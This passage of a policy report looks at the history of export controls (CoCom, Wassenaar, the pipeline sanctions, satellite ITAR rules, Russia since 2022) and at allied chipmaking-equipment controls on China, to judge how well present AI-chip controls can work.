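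Every company in the Toshiba deal came from a CoCom country, so a larger membership would not have prevented it, though more Japanese and Norwegian inspectors might have. The case therefore supports putting enforcement first, but the failure was in those countries' enforcement, and stricter American rules would not have helped. A speaker at a Heritage Foundation discussion pointed out that only Japanese law could reach Toshiba before it made the sale. The foreign direct product rule now gives Washington some power over foreign firms before they ship, but Japanese officials are still responsible for inspections in Japan.

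The case also shows why a leak does more harm with some products than with others. Eight machines, sold for about $28 million, could shape propellers for years, so if one firm in a nearly complete coalition sells a few advanced machine tools, the target may have most of what it needs. An AI chip provides only its own computing, so smugglers would have to get thousands of chips through to supply a large data centre. This difference argues for particularly firm enforcement of the controls on chipmaking equipment. However, the Soviet buyers also received installation, spare parts and a five-year service agreement. A Chinese factory with a diverted lithography machine and no help from its maker would find it much harder to keep the machine running.

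Earlier French sales may also have contributed to the breach. Toshiba at first turned the Soviet buyers down, but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government later said that those machines were only "slightly above" the CoCom limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". When members of a coalition comply because they trust the others to do the same, one member's breach gives the rest a reason to stop.

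### How far the embargo set the Soviet Union back

Three assessments made at the time suggest that CoCom caused some delay. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. In 1982 the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits (chips) in its weapons. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet technology imports, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Lind and Mastanduno cite all three and regard the overall effect as plausible but hard to measure.

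Mountain's figure of a five-year lead includes any gap that would have existed without the controls. If Soviet industry would have been three years behind anyway, the controls account for only two of the five years. Official estimates of the lead also differ. The Pentagon later used documents from a source inside the KGB to calculate that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Mountain's figure, from 1978, is less than half the Pentagon's later estimate for roughly the same period. Either the two estimates measured different things, or nobody knew the size of the gap to within five years.

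The CIA's finding is more useful for comparing strict rules with broad ones. If laxer enforcement sped up the Soviet Union, firmer enforcement must have been slowing it down, though the agency did not say by how much. The KGB set up a directorate for acquiring Western technology in 1963, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 of its officers worked on this around the world, some 60 of them near Silicon Valley. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. That figure does not measure the embargo's effect, which depends on how much technology the Soviet Union wanted but failed to get.

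The larger difficulty is that the Soviet economy would have lagged even without an embargo. Factory managers had to meet quotas, and trying a new process put those quotas at risk. They had no competitors and could not easily find suppliers for parts not included in the plan. When engineers copied a Western chip plant, the copy was outdated by the time they finished. Hanson found that Soviet managers in the chemical industry remained so dependent on their foreign suppliers that one group made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to tell the operator to turn the valve three times counterclockwise with both hands.

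Export controls and bad management could each explain why the Soviet Union stayed behind, and there is no way to observe how it would have done without the embargo. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the economic system mattered more. That may be right, but the two causes could also have reinforced each other. A country that can't improve on the technology it buys has to buy the next version too, which leaves it more exposed to an embargo. If the causes did reinforce each other, Soviet inefficiency made CoCom look more effective than the same controls would be against a country that learns quickly. Either way, the years of delay estimated for the Soviet Union are a poor guide to the delay China would face.

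### Lind and Mastanduno's lessons and the present controls

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom's history. Controls that start small keep growing, which makes them harder to enforce and encourages partners to defect. The target gets much of the technology anyway. Coordinating controls causes resentment even among close allies. They expect all three problems to be worse today.

They explain the growth of controls with reasons that apply to any long rivalry: civilian technology helps the military, politicians use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and nobody in Congress wants to look soft. The American rules of 2023 and 2024 fit this explanation well. But it treats all growth alike, and the effect of adding an item depends greatly on how widely that item is made. Manufacturers all over the world were making personal computers when Washington tried to restrict them in the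 1980s. By contrast, three companies in two allied countries made nearly all high-bandwidth memory when Washington added it in December 2024, and the addition closed a gap in the controls. The growth has not been steady either. Since their article appeared, Washington has loosened one part of the controls by licensing the H200 for China, and then extended another by restricting the renting of chips abroad.

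The present controls compare best with CoCom on supply. Lind and Mastanduno regard technology as highly concentrated among the United States and its allies in both periods. For the most important items, though, it is more concentrated now. The Soviet Union found suppliers of advanced milling machines in both Japan and France, and Toshiba's French competitors were willing to sell when Toshiba hesitated. China's only possible supplier of EUV machines is ASML.

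The second lesson depends on how capable the target is, and China is more capable than the Soviet Union was. Its firms compete at home and abroad, and Lind and Mastanduno note that it makes about 80% of the world's lithium-ion batteries and has a similar share of solar-cell exports. They add that SMIC has produced advanced chips without EUV, and that DeepSeek's success suggests scarcity may even be speeding up Chinese innovation. These examples are not equally strong evidence. China came to lead in batteries and solar cells while it could buy foreign equipment freely, so its lead shows how well it learns without export controls. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so its success is better evidence of where officials first set the limit than of whether a limit can work.

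They also argue both that China is obtaining the restricted technology and that the scarcity created by the controls is making its firms more inventive. Both can be partly true, but the claims are in tension, because the more of the technology China obtains, the less scarcity there is to drive invention. Soviet engineers who wanted to copy a design could also benefit from a few stolen samples, whereas a Chinese developer needs tens of thousands of working chips and would get little use from a small supply.

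The third lesson applies best to chip controls. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and repeated crises over Berlin and Cuba reminded them of the threat. Trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, was at most a tenth of their total trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. It also poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands, on which the lithography controls depend. Governments quarrelled even in the easier conditions of the Cold War, so it is reasonable to expect more trouble now.

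The present coalition also has no equivalent of CoCom's regular meetings, where decisions took effect for all members at once. Washington negotiates with each government separately and has announced its rules before its partners were ready. Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile goods, including the older lithography machines that SMIC now relies on. Those purchases were legal, and stricter American rules could not have prevented them because the coalition was incomplete.

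Some former officials and analysts have proposed a new CoCom to solve this. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it, because a formal regime would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between their main ally and their main customer, and some might refuse. An informal regime might avoid this problem. By their own account, the original CoCom was informal, and secret at first, because many of its members did not want to be seen making such a choice.

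### Wassenaar: more members and weaker duties

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Western Europe no longer faced the threat that had justified the cost of the controls, and it wanted to bring Russia into the world economy. For 44 years, much the same countries had restricted much the same kinds of goods, although they loosened and tightened the rules many times. CoCom's narrow lists probably helped it last that long, but how quickly it ended suggests that fear of the Soviet Union helped more.

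Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members to CoCom's 17, Russia among them.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at most | 42 |
| Target | Soviet bloc and other communist states | None |
| Sale of a listed item | The most sensitive needed every member's consent | Each government decides for itself |
| If another member has refused the same sale | Forbidden | Allowed after consultation |

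Wassenaar could have more members than CoCom because its members promised less. Governments that disagree about who is dangerous can still agree to keep a common list and tell one another what they have sold, but they could not agree to give each other vetoes. An American official told the Senate in 2000 that Wassenaar "is not and cannot be COCOM", and in 2001 the Senate's banking committee called it "the least effective" of the international export-control regimes.

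The number of members can rise while breadth falls, because a member adds breadth only if it actually restricts the item to the same target. Lind and Mastanduno note that EUV machines are on Wassenaar's list, so all 42 member governments have accepted that the machines are sensitive. But Wassenaar does not oblige any of them to keep the machines from China, which has none because the Dutch government refuses to license their export.

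## Other controls in which breadth and stringency came apart

CoCom's membership and lists changed slowly, so its history seldom shows the effect of strict rules in a narrow coalition, or looser rules in a broad one. Three other cases show this more clearly. In 1982 the United States imposed strict rules that its allies rejected, and from 1999 it controlled commercial satellites more strictly than its competitors did. Since 2022 a wide coalition has restricted exports to Russia, but China has stayed out.

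### The Siberian gas pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law and began arresting leaders of Solidarity, the independent trade union. The Reagan administration held the Soviet Union partly responsible, and on 29 December it suspended licences for high-technology exports to the Soviet Union and required licences for more kinds of oil and gas equipment.

The sanctions threatened a pipeline that was to carry gas from the Urengoy field in Siberia to Western Europe. European firms had contracts to supply the compressors that would push the gas along, and these needed rotors that General Electric had patented. The new rules stopped General Electric from exporting the rotors (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

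No European government joined this part of the sanctions. Nephew (2019) reports in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* that the pipeline would have helped raise Europe's imports of Soviet gas from about 25 billion cubic metres in 1980 to nearly 54 billion by 1988. Washington considered this dependence dangerous, but the Europeans valued the pipeline as an alternative to Middle Eastern oil and a large order for their factories.

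The State Department tried to negotiate a compromise in which the allies would make Soviet borrowing more expensive and the United States would leave existing pipeline contracts alone. The allies raised interest rates on Soviet credit, and the European Community cut its imports from the Soviet Union by about $150 million. But the Defense Department opposed any deal that let the pipeline go ahead. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences.

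European companies began to comply because they had more to lose in the United States than in the Soviet Union, but their governments intervened. Margaret Thatcher told the House of Commons that it was wrong for one powerful nation to stop existing contracts from being fulfilled, and other leaders soon formally ordered their companies to ignore the ban. France threatened to requisition the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, and carry out its order. In August the European Community (1982) formally called on the United States to withdraw the measures.

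Washington penalised the firms that delivered, which also hurt American companies that did business with them. Members of Congress began considering a bill to reverse the penalties. On 13 November, less than five months after extending the ban, Reagan dropped both the extension and the original pipeline sanctions. This also ended the court challenges to his authority, according to Cogswell, so no judge settled whether the extension was legal.

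The Soviet Union completed the pipeline. European firms signed another $1.5 billion of contracts with it in the six months after the dispute, and European customers became more reluctant to depend on American exporters.

The June 1982 extension worked much like today's foreign direct product rule, but European licensees already had the designs and could keep making the equipment. Washington could punish them afterwards but could not quickly stop production. A chip factory that defied the United States today would soon need American spare parts and service, so the threat against it is stronger.

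Even if the allies had respected the ban, it might only have delayed the pipeline. A State Department study found that newly industrialised countries could make up most of the shortfall in Western exports, and Nephew thinks the Soviet Union could have finished the work with its own technology and equipment from other projects. The ban was also too short to show how much delay the same rules would have caused over several years.

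### American satellites and "ITAR-free" competitors

For most of the time since 1976, the United States has controlled commercial satellites as weapons under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department, whose rules were lighter. A congressional committee then found that the American companies Loral and Hughes had helped China, without a licence, to investigate a failed rocket launch. Congress feared that this had also helped China's missile programme, and it returned satellites and their parts to ITAR in March 1999.

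Under ITAR, manufacturers needed approval at every stage of a deal, even with customers in allied countries. Officials refused fewer than 1% of applications between 2003 and 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). But they took more than three months on average to approve an agreement to share technical help. Companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over those four years to ITAR, mainly to such delays. The refusal rate therefore understates how strict the rules were.

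Few other countries treated commercial satellites as arms, and European manufacturers used the difference to win customers. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly had no parts that ITAR covered. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in 2005. The European Space Agency also paid European firms to develop alternatives to American components.

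The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) surveyed American companies, universities and other organisations in the industry. Of these, 257 said the controls had led foreign customers to avoid American products or design them out, and 128 said the controls had helped create foreign competitors. Some customers would pay more to avoid an American supplier.

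The American share of the market fell after 1999, but the size of the fall differs across the three measures the Air Force Research Laboratory gives.

| Measure of the US share | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

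Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator and are large and expensive. The second measure also includes the many small satellites that American firms built in the late 1990s for networks in low orbit. Iridium alone launched 88 between 1997 and 1999. Those networks raised the American share just before the rules changed, so some of the later fall would have happened anyway.

Other estimates of the damage are larger. The Space Review puts the fall at 33 percentage points, from 83% to 50%, though it does not attribute the whole fall to the controls. The industry's trade association, AIA, estimated that the rules cost satellite makers $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009.

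Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that such estimates overstate the harm the controls did. There was a recession in the early 2000s, and many telecommunications companies, which bought satellites, collapsed. The industry also records revenue when a satellite goes into orbit, often three years or more after the customer ordered it. Many of the satellites launched between 1996 and 1998 were therefore ordered under ITAR, before the rules were relaxed, so their sales don't measure how well American firms did without it.

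Hoffner's most important evidence is that the American share of revenue recovered to 69% in 2013, while ITAR still applied. That recovery would be surprising if the rules had done as much lasting damage as the industry claimed. But the Air Force Research Laboratory notes that the revenue figures include satellites built for governments. A few expensive American military satellites could raise the American share in a given year even if commercial customers still preferred European ones. Hoffner also accepts that the share might have been higher without the controls.

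American firms probably did lose some sales because of the controls, especially to customers who wanted a Chinese launch. The 10-point fall in geostationary satellites is a better measure of the damage than the 21-point fall in revenue, and the recession must account for part of it. The companies' estimates of lost sales are less reliable, since the companies stood to gain from looser rules and couldn't know which contracts they would have won.

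All these figures measure what the controls cost American manufacturers and give little indication of what China lost. After 1999 Chinese operators stopped choosing satellites subject to American rules and bought European ones instead, according to The Space Review. The supplier-share arithmetic predicts this kind of backfill when a capable supplier stays outside the controls. Enforcement also failed. The State Department found that the best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite, the Spacebus 4000, had contained controlled American parts all along, because suppliers such as the New York firm Aeroflex had not obtained licences.

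In November 2014, with Congress's permission, the government moved control of commercial satellite exports back to the Commerce Department. It kept the ban on sales to China, including sales of foreign satellites with any American content, so most of the relief went to sales between allies. This suggests that much of the strictness added in 1999 applied to trade that did not supply China, though looser rules for allies create some risk that they will pass the technology on.

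### Russia's imports since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and other suppliers, including South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Singapore, restricted exports of goods that Russia's military needed. Their list of the highest-priority goods has 50 types of product, from chips to machine tools. China did not join, nor had it joined the narrower 2014 sanctions that the trade model simulated.

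Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures, so researchers add up what other countries report selling to it. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) find in the first edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, their survey for the KSE Institute in Kyiv, that Russia's imports of these goods quickly fell to well under half their pre-invasion average. Sales from China had begun to recover by late 2022, and China's share of the total rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%.

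Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) report in the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that total imports have not returned to pre-war levels, even though Russia's arms factories need more components than before. But in April 2024 researchers from the KSE Institute and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, including Hilgenstock, found that imports of battlefield goods were close to their level before the invasion, as the journalist Ben Aris reported. The disagreement may come from the data. Risinger and colleagues warn that sellers' governments miss many of the sales recorded by Russian customs, particularly those from China and Hong Kong, so the newer figures probably overstate the fall.

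The total also hides large differences between products.

| Product | Main suppliers before the invasion | Main replacements | Imports since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The Netherlands | Hong Kong | Much lower |
| Power converters | China and coalition countries, about equally | China | Chinese sales replaced nearly all of the coalition's |
| Bearings and optical parts | China, France, Germany, Britain | Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Thailand | Probably little lower |
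| Computer-controlled machine tools | Coalition countries | China | Higher |

Chips were the hardest to replace. Before 2022 Russia imported $80 million to $100 million of the most sensitive kinds each month, according to *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*. In December 2021 the figure exceeded $160 million, possibly because Russia was stockpiling. Hong Kong has since become the largest source, but its sales hardly match what the Netherlands alone used to supply.

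Many of the chips from Hong Kong are probably Western ones that traders have resold. ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) describes research by a campaign group that traced hundreds of Western components through merchants in Hong Kong and mainland China. They included products of the Dutch chipmaker NXP and the German chipmaker Infineon. China couldn't make enough good substitutes for these chips, so Russia depended on smuggling. Stricter enforcement by the coalition could therefore have reduced Russia's supply further.

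Machine tools show why a large market share may not amount to control. Coalition countries had supplied the overwhelming majority before the war, but Chinese firms could make good enough machines and expanded their sales. China now charges Russia about four times what it charges other customers. If the rise in Russia's imports is measured in dollars, as most of the trade figures are, Russia may be getting fewer machines than before.

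Researchers disagree about how much trade was rerouted through Russia's neighbours. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, finds that direct European sales fell sharply while China, India, Turkey and some countries on the Caspian Sea sold Russia more similar goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock find little evidence of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union, which includes Kazakhstan. The main exception is network equipment, which Sweden, Latvia and the United States began sending in larger amounts to the union's other members. Both findings could be correct, because Kazakhstan can sell Russia several times as much as before and still supply a small part of what the coalition once did.

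American pressure sometimes closed such routes without adding a member to the coalition. India's monthly sales of one group of electronic goods to Russia rose from no more than about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, a US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face sanctions for handling such trade. The timing suggests the warning worked after a short delay, though sales can fall in a single month for other reasons. China kept selling to Russia despite the same threat.

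### The price Russia pays

Even where Russia found other suppliers, it paid more. A Bank of Finland study found that prices of controlled goods from China rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere (The Moscow Times, 2025). Across 14 supplier countries, the average rise was 75%, while the prices of Russia's other imports did not change (Ukrinform, *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*).

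Such price rises can hide a fall in the quantity of imports when only spending is measured. Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so the average price had roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.02).

Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate a much higher mark-up for China, about 300% in 2025, meaning that Russian buyers paid Chinese sellers about four times as much for priority goods as other customers did. They also find that, across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above the average world price for most of the war. Both results can be true because Chinese goods are often cheap by world standards, and because Russia pays little or no premium to its other suppliers for some of the largest categories.

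These mark-ups are rough because each customs category includes products of very different quality. Russia already paid China more than other buyers did in 2021, perhaps because it ordered better versions or smaller amounts. The Bank of Finland's comparison of price changes partly avoids this problem, since a quality difference that existed in both years would not affect it. An increase of 75% to 87% is therefore the safer estimate of how much the controls raised prices, although Russia's greater demand for military goods must also have raised them.

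The supplier-share formula would have predicted a milder effect, because it assumes outside suppliers keep their prices the same. China raised its prices once Russia had few other sellers. A coalition can therefore impose large costs even when a major supplier stays out, but that supplier receives much of the money and has a reason to keep selling.

### What statistical studies of sanctions find

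Individual cases can mislead, so researchers have also compared large numbers of sanctions. The best-known collection is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott first published in 1985 and later expanded. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning government wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success, which about a third of the cases reached.

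International cooperation was slightly lower in the successes than in the failures. A country that wants a small concession from a weak neighbour can act alone, but it looks for partners when it wants something sanctions rarely achieve, such as getting an army to withdraw or a government to give up power. The difference therefore doesn't show that coalitions make sanctions less effective.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose sanctions by one country work in 50% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones, and a coalition raises both rates by 10 percentage points. If four-fifths of the one-country cases are easy and four-fifths of the coalition cases are hard, one-country sanctions succeed 42% of the time. Coalition sanctions succeed only 28% of the time, even though a coalition improves the odds in both easy and hard cases.

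Daniel Drezner tested several explanations in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) and found most support for a different one, that coalitions break up because once some countries give up a market, the others can profit by returning to it. He found that cooperation hurt when governments had only an informal agreement but helped when an international organisation supported the sanctions. Such an organisation can expose members that cheat and gives a government an answer to exporters who want the rules relaxed.

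Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan returned to the question in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009), using a much larger set of cases from 1971 to 2000, including threats that governments never carried out. In these data, sanctions by several countries succeeded more often than sanctions by one, and international institutions again improved the results. The different result suggests that the older finding depended partly on which cases researchers had collected, which makes it hard to argue from the statistics that coalitions make sanctions less effective.

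Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) finds that American sanctions are less likely to work when countries outside the coalition greatly increase their trade with the target. Many of these countries are American allies whose firms see a chance to profit, and Dubai's trade with Iran is one of the book's main examples. The United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, supplied about 5% of Russia's priority imports in 2023, according to an earlier KSE Institute investigation that Risinger and colleagues cite.

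Hufbauer and his co-authors found that successful sanctions tended to be shorter than failed ones, and they advised governments to impose sanctions quickly and at full strength. Sanctions may lose force as targets adapt, but governments also usually lift them when the target gives in, so successes will tend to be short even if the pressure never weakens. The difference in length therefore can't show how much adaptation contributes to it.

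### Changing a policy and denying a technology

Most of these studies count sanctions as successful if the target changes its behaviour. Casey notes that governments also use export controls to stop foreigners from acquiring particular goods or to signal disapproval. The satellite controls were mainly meant to keep technology from China, and there was no demand that China could meet to have them lifted. They therefore could not count as successful by the usual test, however much technology they kept from China.

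The same controls can also succeed at one aim and fail at the other. Russia has continued its war, so the controls have not changed its policy, but it has received fewer chips and paid more for many other goods. A target may also give in to a threat before it loses a single shipment, in which case coercion would have succeeded without the coalition showing that it could cut off the target's supplies. The Reagan administration never settled on one aim. It presented the pipeline sanctions as a punishment for events in Poland, but some of its members had wanted to stop the pipeline long before then.

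Duration means almost the opposite for a control that denies technology. Sanctions meant to free a political prisoner have failed so far if they are still in force after ten years, but a ban on a machine has worked that whole time if the target still can't obtain or copy it. The finding that successful sanctions are short is therefore not evidence against keeping a chip control for a long time.

The findings about third countries and weak coalitions apply more directly, because both concern whether the target can still buy the goods. Early's work is relevant to places that resell AI chips or rent them out, and Drezner's to the risk that a supplier will return to the Chinese market when others hold back. Neither study can be used to estimate how much computing power China would gain, because both compare whole sanctions programmes and record only whether a government gave way.

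## Why allied suppliers join, stay out or resist

When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, Japanese and European firms could still legally sell China most of the same kinds of machine. Their governments adopted controls in 2023 that were looser than the American ones. Trade in the months between is the closest thing to a direct test of backfill in chipmaking, meaning whether foreign suppliers replace the sales American firms can no longer make.

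### Who sold more to China

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, uses that trade to estimate the effect. It covers monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024, sorted into 32 customs categories, 17 of them for equipment and 13 for chips. The American rules that took effect in October 2022 and November 2023 affected five of the equipment categories and 11 of the chip categories.

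China was building factories at the time, so sales to it could have risen without the controls. To account for this, the economists compare the growth in a country's exports of controlled products to China with the growth in its exports of the same products to other countries and of uncontrolled products to China. Suppose Japan's sales of a controlled tool to China double, while its sales of that tool elsewhere rise by 20%, its sales of uncontrolled tools to China rise by 30% and its sales of uncontrolled tools elsewhere stay level. The estimated effect of the controls is then a 28% rise (2 ÷ (1.2 × 1.3) ≈ 1.28).

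By this measure American chip exports to China fell by about 22%, although the estimate is only weakly significant. The six other exporters sold China about 66% more equipment than they otherwise would have, worth roughly $11 billion a year. The EU's equipment exports rose by 139%, Singapore's by 94% and Japan's by 65%, while Taiwan's fell by 38%.

Chinese firms were probably buying ahead of the Japanese and Dutch rules as well as replacing American suppliers, and Bonnet and colleagues mention both motives. Backfill alone would have replaced lost American sales, but American equipment exports to China didn't measurably fall, and China's total equipment imports were nearly twice as high in December 2023 as a year earlier. The rise in exports from the other countries appeared in June 2023, about eight months after October 2022 and just before the Japanese rules took effect in July and the Dutch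 rules in September.

The estimated rise also depends on the comparison, shrinking from 66% to about 37% when the economists allow for changes in each country's demand for broader groups of products. And the customs categories combine the advanced machines that American firms had to withhold with older ones that anyone could still sell. As the supplier-share arithmetic implied, American controls alone did not sharply reduce China's total supply of tools. But there could still have been a real shortage of the few most advanced machines, hidden by a surge in older ones.

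For chips, by contrast, exports to China from the six other exporters showed no clear change overall, as we would expect if nobody outside the United States could replace the controlled chips. But the categories cover every kind of chip, so they could hide a large change in AI chip exports. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by 26%, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to Taiwan's close ties with the American industry. American law may also explain some of the fall, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and the foreign direct product rule covers TSMC's factories.

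The Commission acts for the countries whose toolmakers gained most. The working paper, which does not state the Commission's position, concludes that governments should coordinate controls instead of imposing them alone.

Customs data record where a machine was shipped from, not which company sold it. American toolmakers have large factories in Singapore and Malaysia, so part of Singapore's 94% rise may come from American companies. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* avoids this problem by using the financial reports of the six largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron and Advantest in Japan. The three American firms' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML and the Japanese firms also did better in China than in the rest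 of the world.

These sales figures indicate that American firms were not losing their Chinese customers to Dutch and Japanese firms. CSIS attributes the pattern to stockpiling by Chinese factories. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International both said that Chinese buyers were struggling to "digest" the equipment they had bought, and a Lam Research executive described similar behaviour in August. Chinese toolmakers were still too small to fill much of the gap. They supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023 according to CSIS, or 15% according to Bernstein, and nearly all of what they supplied was for older kinds of chip.

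CSIS accepts money from governments and companies, and its paper argues against the claim that controls simply backfire. The paper's sales figures come from audited accounts, but they can't show what each firm would have sold without the controls. American toolmakers could have lost business to rivals and still grown, because the whole market was growing.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, has produced a much larger estimate of backfill. It modelled a complete end to American chip sales to China, a policy that Washington has not adopted. It estimated that American firms would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year, with rivals in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan among the main winners. Most of those sales are of ordinary chips that several countries make, so the estimate illustrates why a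 ban on such chips would need many members. It has little bearing on the best AI chips, for which Chinese buyers have no foreign alternative to American designs.

### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

American officials spent months asking the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow the October 2022 rules, and in January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding. That March, the Dutch government told its parliament that it wanted to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term dependence on others and preserve the country's technological lead. It also had its own reasons to worry about Chinese buyers. CSIS cites a report in the Dutch newspaper NRC that an ASML employee who had stolen trade secrets later worked for Huawei.

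Japan and the Netherlands also depend on the United States. Japan relies on it for defence, and the Dutch company ASML relies on it for parts. ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for its machines, so the US government could have restricted many of ASML's sales without Dutch consent. With a national rule, the Dutch government could at least make those decisions itself.

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government named China. The Dutch rule requires a licence to export the listed machines to any country outside the EU. The Japanese rule also covers every destination, with simpler licences for friendly countries. Like CoCom's secrecy, this helped to avoid a public quarrel with the target.

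The agreement left large gaps. The Dutch covered ASML's newer immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water, but not two older models that can also help make fairly advanced chips. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over sales of those models to advanced Chinese factories, on the grounds that the machines contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licence for them, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington. This was a small case of compulsion, and it ended with a stricter Dutch rule.

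Servicing is now the gap that matters most to Washington. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Dutch and Japanese firms are still allowed to maintain machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including models they can no longer sell there. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from this work. US rules restrict the work of US citizens and residents as well as exports of goods, and the allies have no equally broad rule.

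Besides making repairs, toolmakers' service engineers helped to plan and install equipment in advanced Chinese factories before October 2022, CSIS reports. They also trained the staff and sometimes researched new manufacturing processes for the customer. Lithography machines need regular calibration and replacement parts. Without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would start producing more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

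IO+ also reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's machines for three years of expansion. If both figures are right, a new ban on sales would hardly affect those two companies until about 2029, but by 2028 a ban on servicing would reduce the output of machines already in use. The servicing estimate is less certain, because Chinese engineers have had years to learn the machines and can take parts from the stockpile.

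### What allied laws allow

All five governments below can require licences for goods that no international arrangement lists, so a lack of legal power does not explain why allies' rules are looser.

| Supplier | Legal basis | How it has gone beyond the international lists |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU dual-use regulation, which lets a member add controls for public security | Licences for advanced lithography and deposition tools since September 2023 |
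| Germany | The same regulation and Germany's own foreign trade law | National controls on some chip and quantum technology since July 2024 |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Extra controls on exports to Russia since 2022 |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |

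Allied export laws differ from American law mainly in what they cover besides shipments of listed goods. The Dutch government has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so it can stop a machine from leaving the Netherlands but can't stop a factory elsewhere from selling something made with Dutch machines. The EU regulation also covers technical help mainly where it might serve a weapon or a military user, so a Dutch official could more easily refuse to license a controlled spare part for a Chinese factory than forbid an engineer to visit the factory.

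Germany has no rival to ASML, but two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the optics and lasers in ASML's most advanced machines. German controls on those parts would matter if a Chinese firm tried to build a similar machine. The EU's export control regulation lets one member state require licences based on another's national list, so Germany could adopt the Dutch controls without waiting for all 27 governments to agree.

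South Korea has more at risk than the other allied suppliers. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China and need American permission to keep equipping them. The need for permission gives the United States influence over South Korea, but the factories also give China a way to punish South Korea for cooperating.

### A shared threat, payment or compulsion

A coalition is easiest to hold together when its members fear the same country, because each then has its own reason to enforce the rules. Fear of the Soviet Union did much to hold CoCom together. Japan has some of the same motive today because it has a territorial dispute with China and lies close to Taiwan. The Dutch government worries about espionage and dependence, but it has little reason to fear a Chinese attack on the Netherlands.

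The Netherlands has a more immediate reason to fear Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took special powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner was moving the company's technology and production abroad. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages most of the company's chips. These chips are cheap and simple, but cars need hundreds of them, and European carmakers soon warned that production might stop. The Dutch suspended their order in November. The dispute was over control of a company, not an export licence, but it showed the Dutch how much harm another confrontation with China could do.

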